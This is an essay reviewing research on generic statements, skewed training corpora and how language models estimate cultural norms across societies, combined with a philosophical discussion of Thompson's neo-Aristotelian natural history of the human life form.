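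Readers take a general statement to cover more cases than a writer needs to see before making it. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, recount four experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman on invented creatures called lorches. People who read "lorches have purple feathers" took it to cover nearly all lorches, but people often judged the same sentence true when only a minority of lorches had purple feathers. A claim can therefore grow as it passes from person to person, without anybody lying. For example, someone who sees a practice in a third of families might write that people do it, and a reader might then conclude that nearly everyone does.

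Such sentences are common in the text that models learn from, and many are about human beings. For *MGen*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) searched 50 million English documents from a pretraining corpus for sentences that begin with a plural noun and make a general claim. They found 4.1 million, of which 3.2 million had no quantifier and only 173,000 used "most". Leaving aside words like "the", the most common word in the generics was "people", which was not among the top 50 in a sample of the documents those generics came from. Writers making general claims about people evidently tend not to say how many people they mean.

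### From apparent frequency to an accepted generic

How common does a practice have to look before a generic about it seems acceptable? Ryu, Yang and Park fitted a formula to people's ratings in 2022, and Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, used it as the human standard in a test of language models:

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). *P* is how common they think the property is, from 0 to 100. *C* is how strongly the property indicates the kind, also from −3 to +3. More lions are male than have manes, but "lions have manes" sounds better than "lions are male" because having a mane strongly indicates that an animal is a lion and being male does not.

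Putting the invented figures into the formula gives a rough idea of how much the skew can matter. If *C* is 0, the true frequency of 26.5% gives an acceptability of −0.75, so people would tend to reject the generic. The apparent frequency of 68% gives +0.91, so they would tend to accept it. But human customs usually have a high *C* when humans are compared with other animals. For example, any animal that has a nursery is human. If *C* is 3, the generic is acceptable at both frequencies, and the skew hardly matters because even a low frequency is enough.

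The formula is incomplete, though. It was fitted to just 64 sentences, and with *C* at 3 it would also accept "humans speak Portuguese", which nobody accepts. Leslie's argument that the nature of the exceptions also matters suggests what is missing. A drake merely fails to lay eggs, whereas someone in Chennai who doesn't speak Portuguese speaks Tamil, and a concrete alternative like that makes people reject the generic. A skewed corpus may do some of its less obvious harm by hiding such alternatives. Everyone knows that other languages exist, but if a corpus contains very little about how babies sleep in Z, families there will seem to lack a nursery, when in fact they have their own arrangement.

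Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, to rate the same sentences and several hundred more from real texts. The models' ratings combined commonness and distinctiveness in roughly the way human ratings do, though less clearly. The models also gave higher ratings to generics about characteristic properties, as Leslie's account would predict, but not to those about striking ones. In the six smallest models, the researchers also altered the internal activity while the model was reading a sentence. Shifting it in the direction associated with higher prevalence made the models rate generics as more acceptable, so a model's estimate of how common something is seems to influence which generics it accepts.

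The best predictor of a model's rating was its own judgement of whether the sentence was factually true. This is encouraging because a model with accurate information about Y and Z could use it to reject a generic that fits only X. But its truth judgements rose with how common and how characteristic it took the property to be, so a wrong estimate of prevalence could still affect the rating. All the sentences were in English, and the researchers left generics about social groups for later work, so applying the results to human customs is an extrapolation.

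### Do models keep a generic apart from "all"?

Some models can draw the distinction. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) took an experiment that psychologists had done with four-year-olds and repeated it on models that accept pictures as well as text. They told each model that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an invented property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Only two of ten small models passed preliminary tests of whether they could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some". Like children and adults, those two were most ready to extend the property after "all bears", less so after "bears", and least after "some bears".

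Reasoning with generics is harder. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models problems like this one: birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so one may presume that Tweety flies, unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. Several of the best models did very well, but most of the 28 either treated generics as if they meant "all" or failed to separate what one may presume from what strictly follows. Many of those models are now well out of date, so the best models' results are probably the better guide to current ones.

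A model that can tell "most" from a bare generic on a logic problem may still drop the "most" when it writes, so what models write may matter more than how they do on such problems. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether 4,900 summaries of papers from leading science and medical journals made broader claims than the originals. The summaries came from ten models, the newest from early 2025. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For example, one trial had found that a diabetes drug at two particular doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. The summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

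The most common change in the summaries was from a claim with a quantifier to a generic claim. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with medical experts' summaries of the same articles, and telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the overgeneralisation worse. But the summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals, so learning from text does not inevitably lead to broadening. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that post-training contributes, because human raters may prefer confident answers that seem to apply widely.

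*Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up with newer models, found something similar. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues showed 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a set of findings from psychology and medicine, and asked how widely each finding applied, from only the people in the study to all people. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly, and both models read them more broadly. The participants and models also chose which wording would best report a typical result. People mostly preferred "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and its stated reason was often that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek's choices were closer to the human ones.

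These tests used scientific findings, so the output could be compared with an original. A model's answer to a question about how humans live has no single original to check for a dropped "most", but the habit would still affect the answer, and perhaps later models too. Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, scored essays from 0 for entirely specific to 1 for entirely generic. Essays by American schoolchildren and by adults writing for the magazine *Aeon* mostly scored around 0.5 to 0.6, while essays by models, including recent ones, mostly scored around 0.7 to 0.8. The scores agreed only moderately with human ratings of the same texts, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously. Developers who train on model-written essays are replacing accounts of particular lives with remarks about people in general.

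### Can't a model just keep track of who is speaking?

One objection is that this argument treats language models as if they averaged over all their training text, which a capable model does not do. To be accurate, its next-word predictions have to depend on the kind of text, since "the bride wore" continues differently on a wedding site in Delhi than on one in Ohio. A good model therefore learns roughly how common a practice is in each place, so anyone who asks about Z will get an answer specific to Z.

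The objection is right about how models learn. The probability of an answer is a sum over societies, in which each term is the probability that the context belongs to that society times the probability of the answer given that it does. If the context makes the society clear, one term dominates and averaging across societies is not a concern.

The difficulty is with questions that name no society, such as where people put their babies to sleep, and these are the questions a natural history has to answer. Their wording is evidence about who is speaking. In the invented corpus, 90% of the sentences about people in general come from X, so a model that is good at identifying speakers will infer from the word "people" that the text is probably from X, and continue it accordingly. Its skill at telling societies apart makes it better at predicting the text but does not make the answer true of humanity.

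A model can also take account of which society it is describing and still describe it inaccurately. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models decide whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference, for example about taking off shoes in a host's home. Changing the country in the story shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, while changing the characters' ages or genders shifted them by about 1%, so the models were using the context. They could also match what most people in a five-country survey chose, but they were poor at predicting how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. Human participants agreed with one another least about their own countries. If a model assumed that everyone in a society does what the majority does, it would put the practice in the invented example at 15%, even if it weighted the populations perfectly.

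To get the right answer, a model would have to distinguish the society a text describes from the language and nationality of its author, and work out whom the author meant by "people". It would also have to allow for members of that society omitting what seemed obvious to them and visitors focusing on what they found interesting. Then it would have to weight the results by population. Population figures are easy to find, but predicting text gives a model no reason to apply them. A modern model can do at least some of this when a user asks it to, and post-training could make it do so by default.

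It would also have to account for what the corpus leaves out. Suppose the corpus contained nothing about how babies sleep in Z. X and Y together contribute 22.5 percentage points to the true frequency, and Z could add anything from 0 to 40. Even a flawless reader of that corpus could conclude only that between 22.5% and 62.5% of families put their babies in a separate room.

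## What current models say about human norms

Skewed training text could give a model a distorted picture of human life. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by asking a series of models about values and everyday behaviour and comparing the answers with surveys of people in dozens of countries.

### An early comparison with 65 countries

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of one of OpenAI's GPT models with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The questions came from the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults about religion, family, politics, trust and other subjects. The model answered each question 1,000 times. Overall, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

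For each country, they also calculated the correlation between the model's average answers and the population's, and compared this similarity with the country's cultural distance from the United States. The distance measure comes from Muthukrishna and colleagues, who adapted a statistic from population genetics. It is the share of the variation in two countries' survey answers that lies between the countries rather than among the people within each. In the 49 countries with a distance score, similarity fell as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. This correlation adds less evidence than it seems to, because the distance scores also come from the World Values Survey. If a model answers like Americans, its answers will almost inevitably fit other countries worse the more those countries' answers differ from Americans'. Similarity correlated more strongly with national income per person,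 at 0.85.

In another task, the model had to pick which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, so all these results describe a system several generations behind today's.

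### Ninety societies and 150 everyday scenarios

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) reports a much larger test of newer models. It uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The survey combines 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, rated from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society, and repeated every question five times. They explored the GPT-5 results first, then publicly registered two predictions before testing the other three models.

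Within any one society, the models did well. Their estimates across the 150 scenarios correlated with the real averages at 0.83 to 0.87, so the estimates usually separated what people there accept from what they don't. The ratings were a little too strict, though, at 0.19 to 0.64 points too low on average. Eriksson and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which models estimated American norms better than most human participants did.

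They did much worse on the differences between societies. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the estimates varied as much as the survey averages. The mean ratios were 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for the other two. Small samples exaggerate the variation in the survey averages, but correcting for that only raised the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54.

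The models also often misjudged which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after a correction for noise. The two models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest uncorrected correlations. Reasoning may have helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

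Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that survey respondents said critics would call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about how norms for such behaviours differ. This fits what is known about reporting bias, since travellers read warnings about kissing in public but hardly anyone writes about where it is all right to read a newspaper. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

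There is only weak evidence that the models captured Western societies in more detail than others. Errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings ranged. They also measured how much of each society's departure from the average rating showed up in the models' estimates. Depending on the model, this was 18 to 29% for Western societies (a group that included all of Europe), 18 to 33% for African societies and 26 to 44% for Asian societies.

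The models did little better with the recent past. The researchers asked them to estimate the norms of twenty years earlier in 26 societies surveyed at that time. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction of change in 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 65%, and the other three models in 46 to 52%.

The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and in the average society 70% of respondents were students. The sampling probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its correlation. The societies' answers on belief in God and two other values also agreed fairly well with representative surveys.

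### Why understated variation matters most

The clearest sign that a practice is local is that other societies do things differently. If a model understates those differences, it is harder for someone writing a natural history of human beings to tell which practices are local.

Suppose societies give some behaviour an average rating of +0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, roughly the typical spread in the survey. If the ratings follow a bell curve, people in about 14 of the 90 societies disapprove on balance. If the spread is shrunk to 47% of its real size, as it was in the models' estimates, only one or two societies appear to disapprove. A writer who saw these figures could easily put "humans accept this" in the natural history and treat the remaining societies as oddities. A bias toward permissive societies would do less damage. If it raised every estimate by 0.2 points but left the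 spread alone, about eight societies would still appear to disapprove.

A skewed average is also the easier of the two errors to repair. Anyone who knows how societies differ can correct it by giving each society its proper weight, but reweighting does not help if the estimates for the societies are nearly the same.

Guesses that are sensible individually can still be a bad description when taken together. Someone who knows little about Mongolia should guess something close to the world average. To minimize squared error, a guesser whose estimates correlate with the truth at 0.27 should spread them only 27% as widely as the truth. GPT-5's estimates had about that correlation and were spread 49% as widely, so as individual guesses they were, if anything, too far from the average. A forecaster who knew nothing about tomorrow's weather would likewise do best to predict the average temperature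 for the season every day, but anyone who took a year of those forecasts as a record would conclude that the weather hardly varies from day to day.

Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or the questions failed to bring it out. Within a society, the models' ratings of different scenarios varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as people's did, so the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. Each question concerned a single society, and a model might do better if someone asked it directly how much societies disagree about a behaviour. That experiment would be useful and easy to run.

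### Asking in the local language

All the figures so far come from questions in English. A model may learn more about Vietnamese norms from Vietnamese text, and draw on that when asked in Vietnamese. Eriksson and colleagues tested this on 30 scenarios in 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. The spread in the table is the earlier ratio, as a percentage.

| Model | Spread, English | Spread, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
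|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Every model improved on both measures. The gains in spread were large for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but a model's estimates can vary more without becoming more accurate. To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 about each country in its own language, the spread rose from 41% to 80%, but the share of the real differences it recovered stayed at about 40%. When they asked it about all four countries in Turkish, the spread rose to 74% and the share recovered fell to 24%. Much of the extra variation therefore seems to come from how the model uses the rating scale in another language. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1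 Pro recovered slightly more of the differences in the local languages, but those gains were within the margin of error.

Comparing Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a cleaner test, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two countries, whether the question was in English or Arabic. A shared language may even make it harder for a model to distinguish two societies, since much of the text doesn't show which one the writer comes from.

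### Advice on personal dilemmas

People are more likely to ask a model for advice than for the average rating of a behaviour. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports an April 2026 audit of the advice Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten dilemmas. In one, a family presses someone to accept an arranged marriage. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Versions of the dilemmas covered ten countries and were written in English or the user's language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India".

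Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for each country's values, taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local values. The gap was 0.82 points for India and widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. By topic, it was widest for a wife under pressure to give up her career and for the arranged marriage. The advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey scores. Compared with answers in English that had the same country named, answers in the user's own language were a little more collectivist from Claude and a little more individualist from Gemini.

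Japan was the only country where the gap went the other way, at −0.43. According to the audit, this is because the models give Japanese users advice suited to an old stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan, while modern Japanese respondents are fairly individualist.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gaps, and especially the Japanese result. The audit compares both marriage dilemmas with question 45 of the survey, which it uses to measure attitudes to divorce. But the World Values Survey (2023) lists question 45 in its Australian data as being about greater respect for authority. For three more dilemmas, the audit measures deference to authority with question 71, which the World Values Survey (2024) lists as confidence in the government. Half of the dilemmas are therefore compared with the wrong question. Japan gets the highest possible score, 5.00, on question 45.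 Jeripity Venkata found that the reversal persisted without the marriage and career dilemmas, but the remaining dilemmas include all three that use confidence in the government.

The scoring has problems too. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, and both judges may share the biases of the models they were judging, as the audit acknowledges. Their instructions also named the user's country, so they may have interpreted the same advice differently for users from different countries. Some dilemmas also favor one answer. The person asking about therapy has been anxious for almost a year, feels a need for help and has a doctor's recommendation, so plenty of people in collectivist societies would tell that person to go.

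The scores before any comparison with the survey are more informative. Answers to English questions with no country named averaged 4.23, well toward the individualist end. Naming India in the same questions lowered the average to 3.05, naming Japan lowered it to 3.50, and naming Germany raised it to 4.40. So these models' default advice is probably individualist and changes a good deal when the user names a country. How the advice compares with what people in Lagos or Osaka would give is still unknown.

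### Do the answers resemble any population?

A model whose answers are closest to those of Americans may still not answer much like an American. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, agree with critics that models can't stand in for survey respondents, but think the critics give the wrong reason. They found that models' answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, and that the direction of the bias changes at random from topic to topic. A model with this "machine bias" might answer like a retired Swede about religion and like a young Brazilian about work, so no population would match it overall.

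*Whose Values Prevail?*, a 2025 paper by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues for the Cognitive Science Society, found that a model's answers fit a society better the more Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic it was. The researchers used 47 questions from the World Values Survey and data from 64 countries and territories. They measured how far the model's answers would have to move along each response scale to match a population's answers. When they considered the five traits together, only being rich and being Western still predicted the fit, and being rich was the stronger predictor. The model also represented East Asia and Russia fairly well. Naming the country in the question improved the fit only slightly.

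Qi and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 Instruct, which was already old, partly because newer models such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities. That tendency seems similar to the low variation in answers that Boelaert and colleagues describe. The two results can both be true, because random biases on individual topics partly cancel out over 47 questions, so a modest overall lean toward rich countries could remain visible in the average. Similarly, Atari and colleagues found that their model's nearest neighbours were mostly WEIRD countries, but that it was unlike any population on two of the twenty main dimensions of variation. An AI's natural history of human beings could include some entries that reflect American customs and others that are wrong about everybody.

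The resemblance could also come from the test. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) examined 43 models using questions from the American Community Survey. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the answer labelled A. When the researchers randomized the order of the options to correct for this, the answers were close to uniformly random. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group's answers are most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

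More capable models were also sensitive to question format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the response options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also failed to imitate people from a particular country convincingly when instructed to. Even with the better of two methods, their answers were on average almost twice as far from those of human populations as those populations' answers were from one another.

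Khan and colleagues also re-examined another group's claim that GPT-4o values a life in Pakistan more than one in China, and one in China more than one in the United States. The original experiment forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues added an option for no preference, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. They also found that a country's position on one or two cultural dimensions did little to predict its position on the rest, and this was as true of the human data as of the models. A model that answers like Americans about divorce therefore might not answer like them on other subjects.

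This is a serious problem for studies that treat a model's multiple-choice answers as its values. It is less serious for the 90-society study, in which the models estimated other people's ratings. Eriksson and colleagues also reworded the question and changed the response scale, and all four models understated the variation every time. I would therefore put more weight on this finding than on any ranking of which country a model most resembles.

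### Lean, flattening and stereotyping

Writers on this subject often treat three different findings as one. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025), for example, reviews studies in which models default to Western norms, fail to distinguish between societies, or stereotype non-Western ones, and treats all three as signs of a narrow cultural viewpoint. The table shows how the errors differ, using the earlier example of how many families in the invented societies X, Y and Z give a baby its own room.

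| What the model estimates | X | Y | Z | People in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 20% | 10% | 26.5% |
| With a lean toward X | 90% | 20% | 10% | 68% |
| With differences flattened by half | 58% | 23% | 18% | 26.5% |
| With a stereotype of Z | 90% | 20% | 0% | 22.5% |

A model with only a lean would describe every society correctly when the society was named, but would describe something close to X's habits when none was. A model with only flattening would be right about people in general but wrong about each society. Stereotyping treats everyone in a group as alike, and can exaggerate how far the group differs from others. A model can both flatten and stereotype, because flattening concerns the averages of societies and stereotyping often concerns the people within them. For example, it could underestimate the difference between Japan's average and Nigeria's and still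 assume that every Japanese person follows the Japanese norm.

The evidence for stereotyping is the hardest to interpret. In the experiment on customs and personal preferences, Borah and colleagues found that models were more likely to favor personal preference in Western and Latin American settings and custom in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. That could be a stereotype, but social scientists have found that some societies do enforce their norms more strictly. The stereotyping is clearer in results from CulturalBench, a test that Plum and colleagues describe. When asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, models tended to answer only chopsticks, although spoons were also correct.

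When a claim about "humans" names no society, the lean matters most directly because it affects whose customs the model describes. Flattening affects whether the model then qualifies the claim as true of only some societies. Stereotypes of named groups matter less here, although they can make a group seem so exotic that its practices look like exceptions to how humans live.

Three of these studies came close to testing such claims. Atari and colleagues asked their model 1,100 times to list ten ways an "average person" might complete a sentence beginning "I am". People in WEIRD societies usually mention personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. The model's completions mostly mentioned personal traits, although most of the world's people do not live in WEIRD societies. In one version of their survey, Qi and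 colleagues had the model answer as an average person in an unnamed country, and its answers fitted rich and Western countries best.

The third test used current or nearly current models. Eriksson and colleagues had all four rate the 150 scenarios with no society named, then compared these default ratings with the same model's estimates for each of the 90 societies. The closest match was the United States for three of the models and Australia for Claude Opus 4.6, with the United States second. This was not because the models' estimates made American norms look typical, since those estimates ranked only 40th to 81st in closeness to the average of the other societies. The default ratings were less close to the norms Americans actually reported in the survey, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies.

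All three tests collected ratings, multiple-choice answers or short lists. None of these studies collected a model's general statements about, say, how humans mourn their dead and checked each one against societies that mourn differently.

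## Does it matter that natural history is not statistics?

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of counts, averages and shares, such as pages per speaker or the mean rating of a behaviour. A neo-Aristotelian could reply that none of it bears on a natural history, because natural-historical judgments are not about how common anything is, and skewed text misleads only about how common things are. An AI could therefore learn from badly skewed text and still describe the human life form correctly, just as a zoologist can describe the mayfly without knowing how many there are.

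Thompson gives strong arguments that natural history is not statistics. The reply's weak point is its assumption that skew can distort only statistics.

### Thompson's tests

In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson tries the obvious ways of turning a sentence like "the bobcat breeds in spring" into an ordinary claim about individual bobcats, and finds that they all fail. "All" fails because there are exceptions. "Most" fails because "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is true even though most mayflies die long before they can breed. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of the umbrella jelly's eggs become adults, and Thompson points out that the seas would otherwise soon fill with jelly.

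A trait can also be very common without belonging to a species' natural history. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, imagine that 90% of adults have a heart defect that makes them nap at three every afternoon. The nap would explain a good deal of human behaviour, but it would still be a symptom. They also mention the birds of Chernobyl, which have smaller brains than birds elsewhere. Even if the radiation covered the whole earth, a small brain would still be a defect in those birds.

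Another test is whether two such judgments can be combined. If S's are F and S's are G, then S's are both F and G. Someone who reads that bobcats breed in spring and that they nurse their young for several weeks can conclude that bobcats do both. Two statements about most bobcats can't be combined this way, because if 60 bobcats in 100 have one feature and 60 have another, as few as 20 might have both.

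The same problem arises with higher percentages, though it takes more traits. Suppose that 97% of adults have any given one of the 32 human teeth, and that losing one tooth doesn't make losing another more likely. The share of adults who have all 32 is then 0.97³², or about 38%. Counting one tooth at a time, the share who have every tooth so far falls below half at the twenty-third. "Humans have 32 teeth" is still true. Thompson adds that someone who keeps joining true entries will eventually have a description that is true of the kind but fits no member of it, living or dead.

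Adding "other things being equal" to "bobcats breed in spring" doesn't explain the sentence, because we need to know how bobcats live to interpret the phrase. It could mean "if nothing interferes". But a bobcat cub grows up if its mother nurses it and dies if she leaves it alone, and only someone who already knows how bobcats live can say that nursing isn't interference. The phrase could also mean "in normal conditions". When we say that water is a liquid in normal conditions, we mean roughly at room temperature, which is normal for people, not for water. Bobcats need different conditions. If they breed only at a certain altitude, or only after a hormone is released in late winter, these are further facts about bobcats and belong in the same monograph.

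Thompson also rejects the logician Gottlob Frege's suggestion that "the horse is a four-legged animal" might be about all properly constituted horses. If a properly constituted horse is one that is as it should be in every respect, there is probably no such horse. Any statement about all of them would then be trivially true, including the statement that they have six legs.

### Skewed evidence for a judgment that is not a statistic

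The meaning of a judgment is separate from the evidence people have for it. Thompson compares the naturalist to a linguist, who also makes timeless general statements, about what words mean and how a language works. A grammar of Portuguese is not a tally of things people have said, but a linguist whose informants all came from one village would still write that village's dialect into the grammar, even without counting anything.

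Defenders of the theory accept that a natural history needs evidence. Thompson accepts that many individuals must have many of the features in their kind's natural history. Groll and Lott write that grasping a life form "requires actual fieldwork". On their view, a naturalist has some idea of an animal's life form even at first glimpse, and that idea may be mistaken, but the naturalist's final account rests on observation. Woodcock (2018), a critic of the position, describes it similarly in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*. On Woodcock's account, people create the norms for a species in the sense that they supply the structure of the judgments, and then use observations to test and revise them. Woodcock also cites the philosopher Richard Kim's warning that naturalists who gave up this check would be open to wishful thinking.

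Frequency can be part of this evidence. The jellyfish expert stopped thinking the animal was a deformed cross jelly only after finding two reefs full of similar animals. The monograph does not report how many there were, but the expert would not have recognized a new species without finding so many.

Skewed evidence can spoil a natural history most simply by keeping the naturalist from ever seeing a variant. Male coho salmon come in two forms. Large males fight over females, while small ones, called jacks, mature a year earlier and sneak in to fertilise eggs. A biologist who sampled the river with a wide-meshed net would catch no jacks and might write that the male coho fights for its mates. That description would be incomplete without the jacks, even though it makes no claim about what most males do.

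Thompson's rule for joining judgments can expose such a gap, but only to someone who has evidence of both variants. A reader might accept "people put their babies in a separate room" and also "people sleep next to their babies". Joined, the two sentences give an absurd description of a human family's night, so they can't both be entries in the natural history as they stand. A reader who has met only the first sentence doesn't notice the problem, because it can be joined without absurdity to everything else they know about humans, such as the fact that humans have 32 teeth.

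Skew also affects which practices come with an explanation. According to Thompson, phrases like "in order that" connect the entries in a natural history. A plant has blossoms of a certain kind in order that certain insects will come and spread its pollen. Foot relied on such connections when she distinguished the peacock's tail from the blue tit's patch. Suppose that parents in X, the invented society that writes most of the text, have published many books explaining that a baby should have its own room so that it learns to settle and its parents get some sleep. Visitors to Z may report that mothers there sleep beside their babies, but the visitors may never learn that this lets a mother feed her baby without getting up. X's custom will then look like a working part of human life, while Z's will look like the blue tit's patch, which plays no such part. The wording doesn't reveal this mistake,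 because people explain techniques in the same way, as in Thompson's example that the point of a lye bath is to harden the leather.

Healthy specimens can also look deformed, as the first umbrella jelly did when the expert compared it with cross jellies. A biologist who knows only the fighting coho will probably mistake the first jack they see for a stunted fish. A reader who thinks of the nursery as part of human life may assume that a family in Z cannot afford a second bedroom or has not heard the advice.

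The difference between natural history and statistics makes the problem worse here. If a writer claimed that most families put their babies in a separate room, the true figure in the invented example, 26.5%, would refute the claim. But no figure can refute a natural-historical judgment by itself. Groll and Lott say that tigers have four legs even if a disease has left every living tiger with three. A writer who thinks of the nursery this way can accept the 26.5% and conclude that nearly three-quarters of families are falling short. The mayfly's entry is still right even though most mayflies never breed, but the same reasoning can be used to keep a false entry about people despite good evidence against it.

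Change over time causes a similar difficulty. Woodcock gives the example of the first meerkats to make alarm calls, which were abnormal by the standards of their time, although later meerkats depend on such calls. An emu with small wings likewise seems defective until naturalists think of emus as flightless birds. Woodcock grants that defenders of the theory can revise the natural history in these cases, but someone has to notice that it needs revising. *Changing Our Nature* (2023) argues that ethical naturalists can treat values as both objective and thoroughly historical, because the idea of a life form does not require an unchanging human nature. If that is right, a natural history of humans has to be revised as people's ways of living change, and text from before a change will make the first people to live differently look abnormal.

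The neo-Aristotelian reply is still right that a natural history needs coverage more than correct proportions, since one good study of jacks is enough to change the monograph, whatever share of the males they are. Tamil speakers' share of the web therefore doesn't need to match their share of humanity. But proportions affect coverage when the naturalist can read only a limited number of pages. Tamil speakers make up about 1% of the world's people, while Tamil makes up 0.049% of crawled pages. A naturalist who interviewed 500 people chosen at random from the world's population would have less than a 1% chance of missing Tamil speakers (0.99⁵⁰⁰), but one who read 500 random pages from the crawl would have a 78% chance of finding nothing in Tamil (0.99951⁵⁰⁰).

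A language model trains on far more than 500 pages, so it is very unlikely to miss Tamil families. It can still miss peoples who left no text and practices that nobody wrote down. An AI that writes its natural history after looking up a few hundred documents could miss much more.

### Knowledge from within

Thompson could also reply that people know the most important facts about their life form from within, and that only an outsider, such as a Martian investigator, needs evidence. He argues that a woman in pain knows she is in pain without observing herself. But she could not be in pain if her kind had no capacity for it, just as someone who knows no method of calculation cannot be doing long division, whatever they are doing with a pencil. She can therefore work out that her kind is capable of pain, and likewise of hunger, thought and intentional action.

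An appendix to *The Representation of Life* extends this to justice. Humans who reason well take justice into account. On Thompson's reading of Foot, they know this from the inside rather than by studying human life closely, and the fact that humans reason this way is part of what makes it true. Thompson accepts that their confidence in it must, at a certain level, be groundless.

Thompson holds that the concept "human", as humans have it, works rather like "I". It refers to whatever life form the thinker has, so nobody has to get it from observation. In *Knowledge from experience*, Ordóñez Angulo (2021) argues that this reasoning is unsound and that the concept does depend on experience, even if the general concept of a life form does not.

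Even if Thompson is right, his examples cover very little of human life. The woman in pain learns that her kind has a certain capacity. A mother in X who finds it obvious that a baby needs its own room can infer that human beings are capable of thinking so, but not that human babies need their own rooms. Thompson himself says that all of a person's thoughts manifest the human life form, just as heartbeats do, but that only some are characteristic of it. Someone who makes a moral judgment treats it as characteristic, and is right to do so only if that person's understanding has developed well, which Thompson calls improbable. The mother cannot easily check by introspection whether hers has, because her hunger and the baby's need for a nursery may seem equally plain to her.

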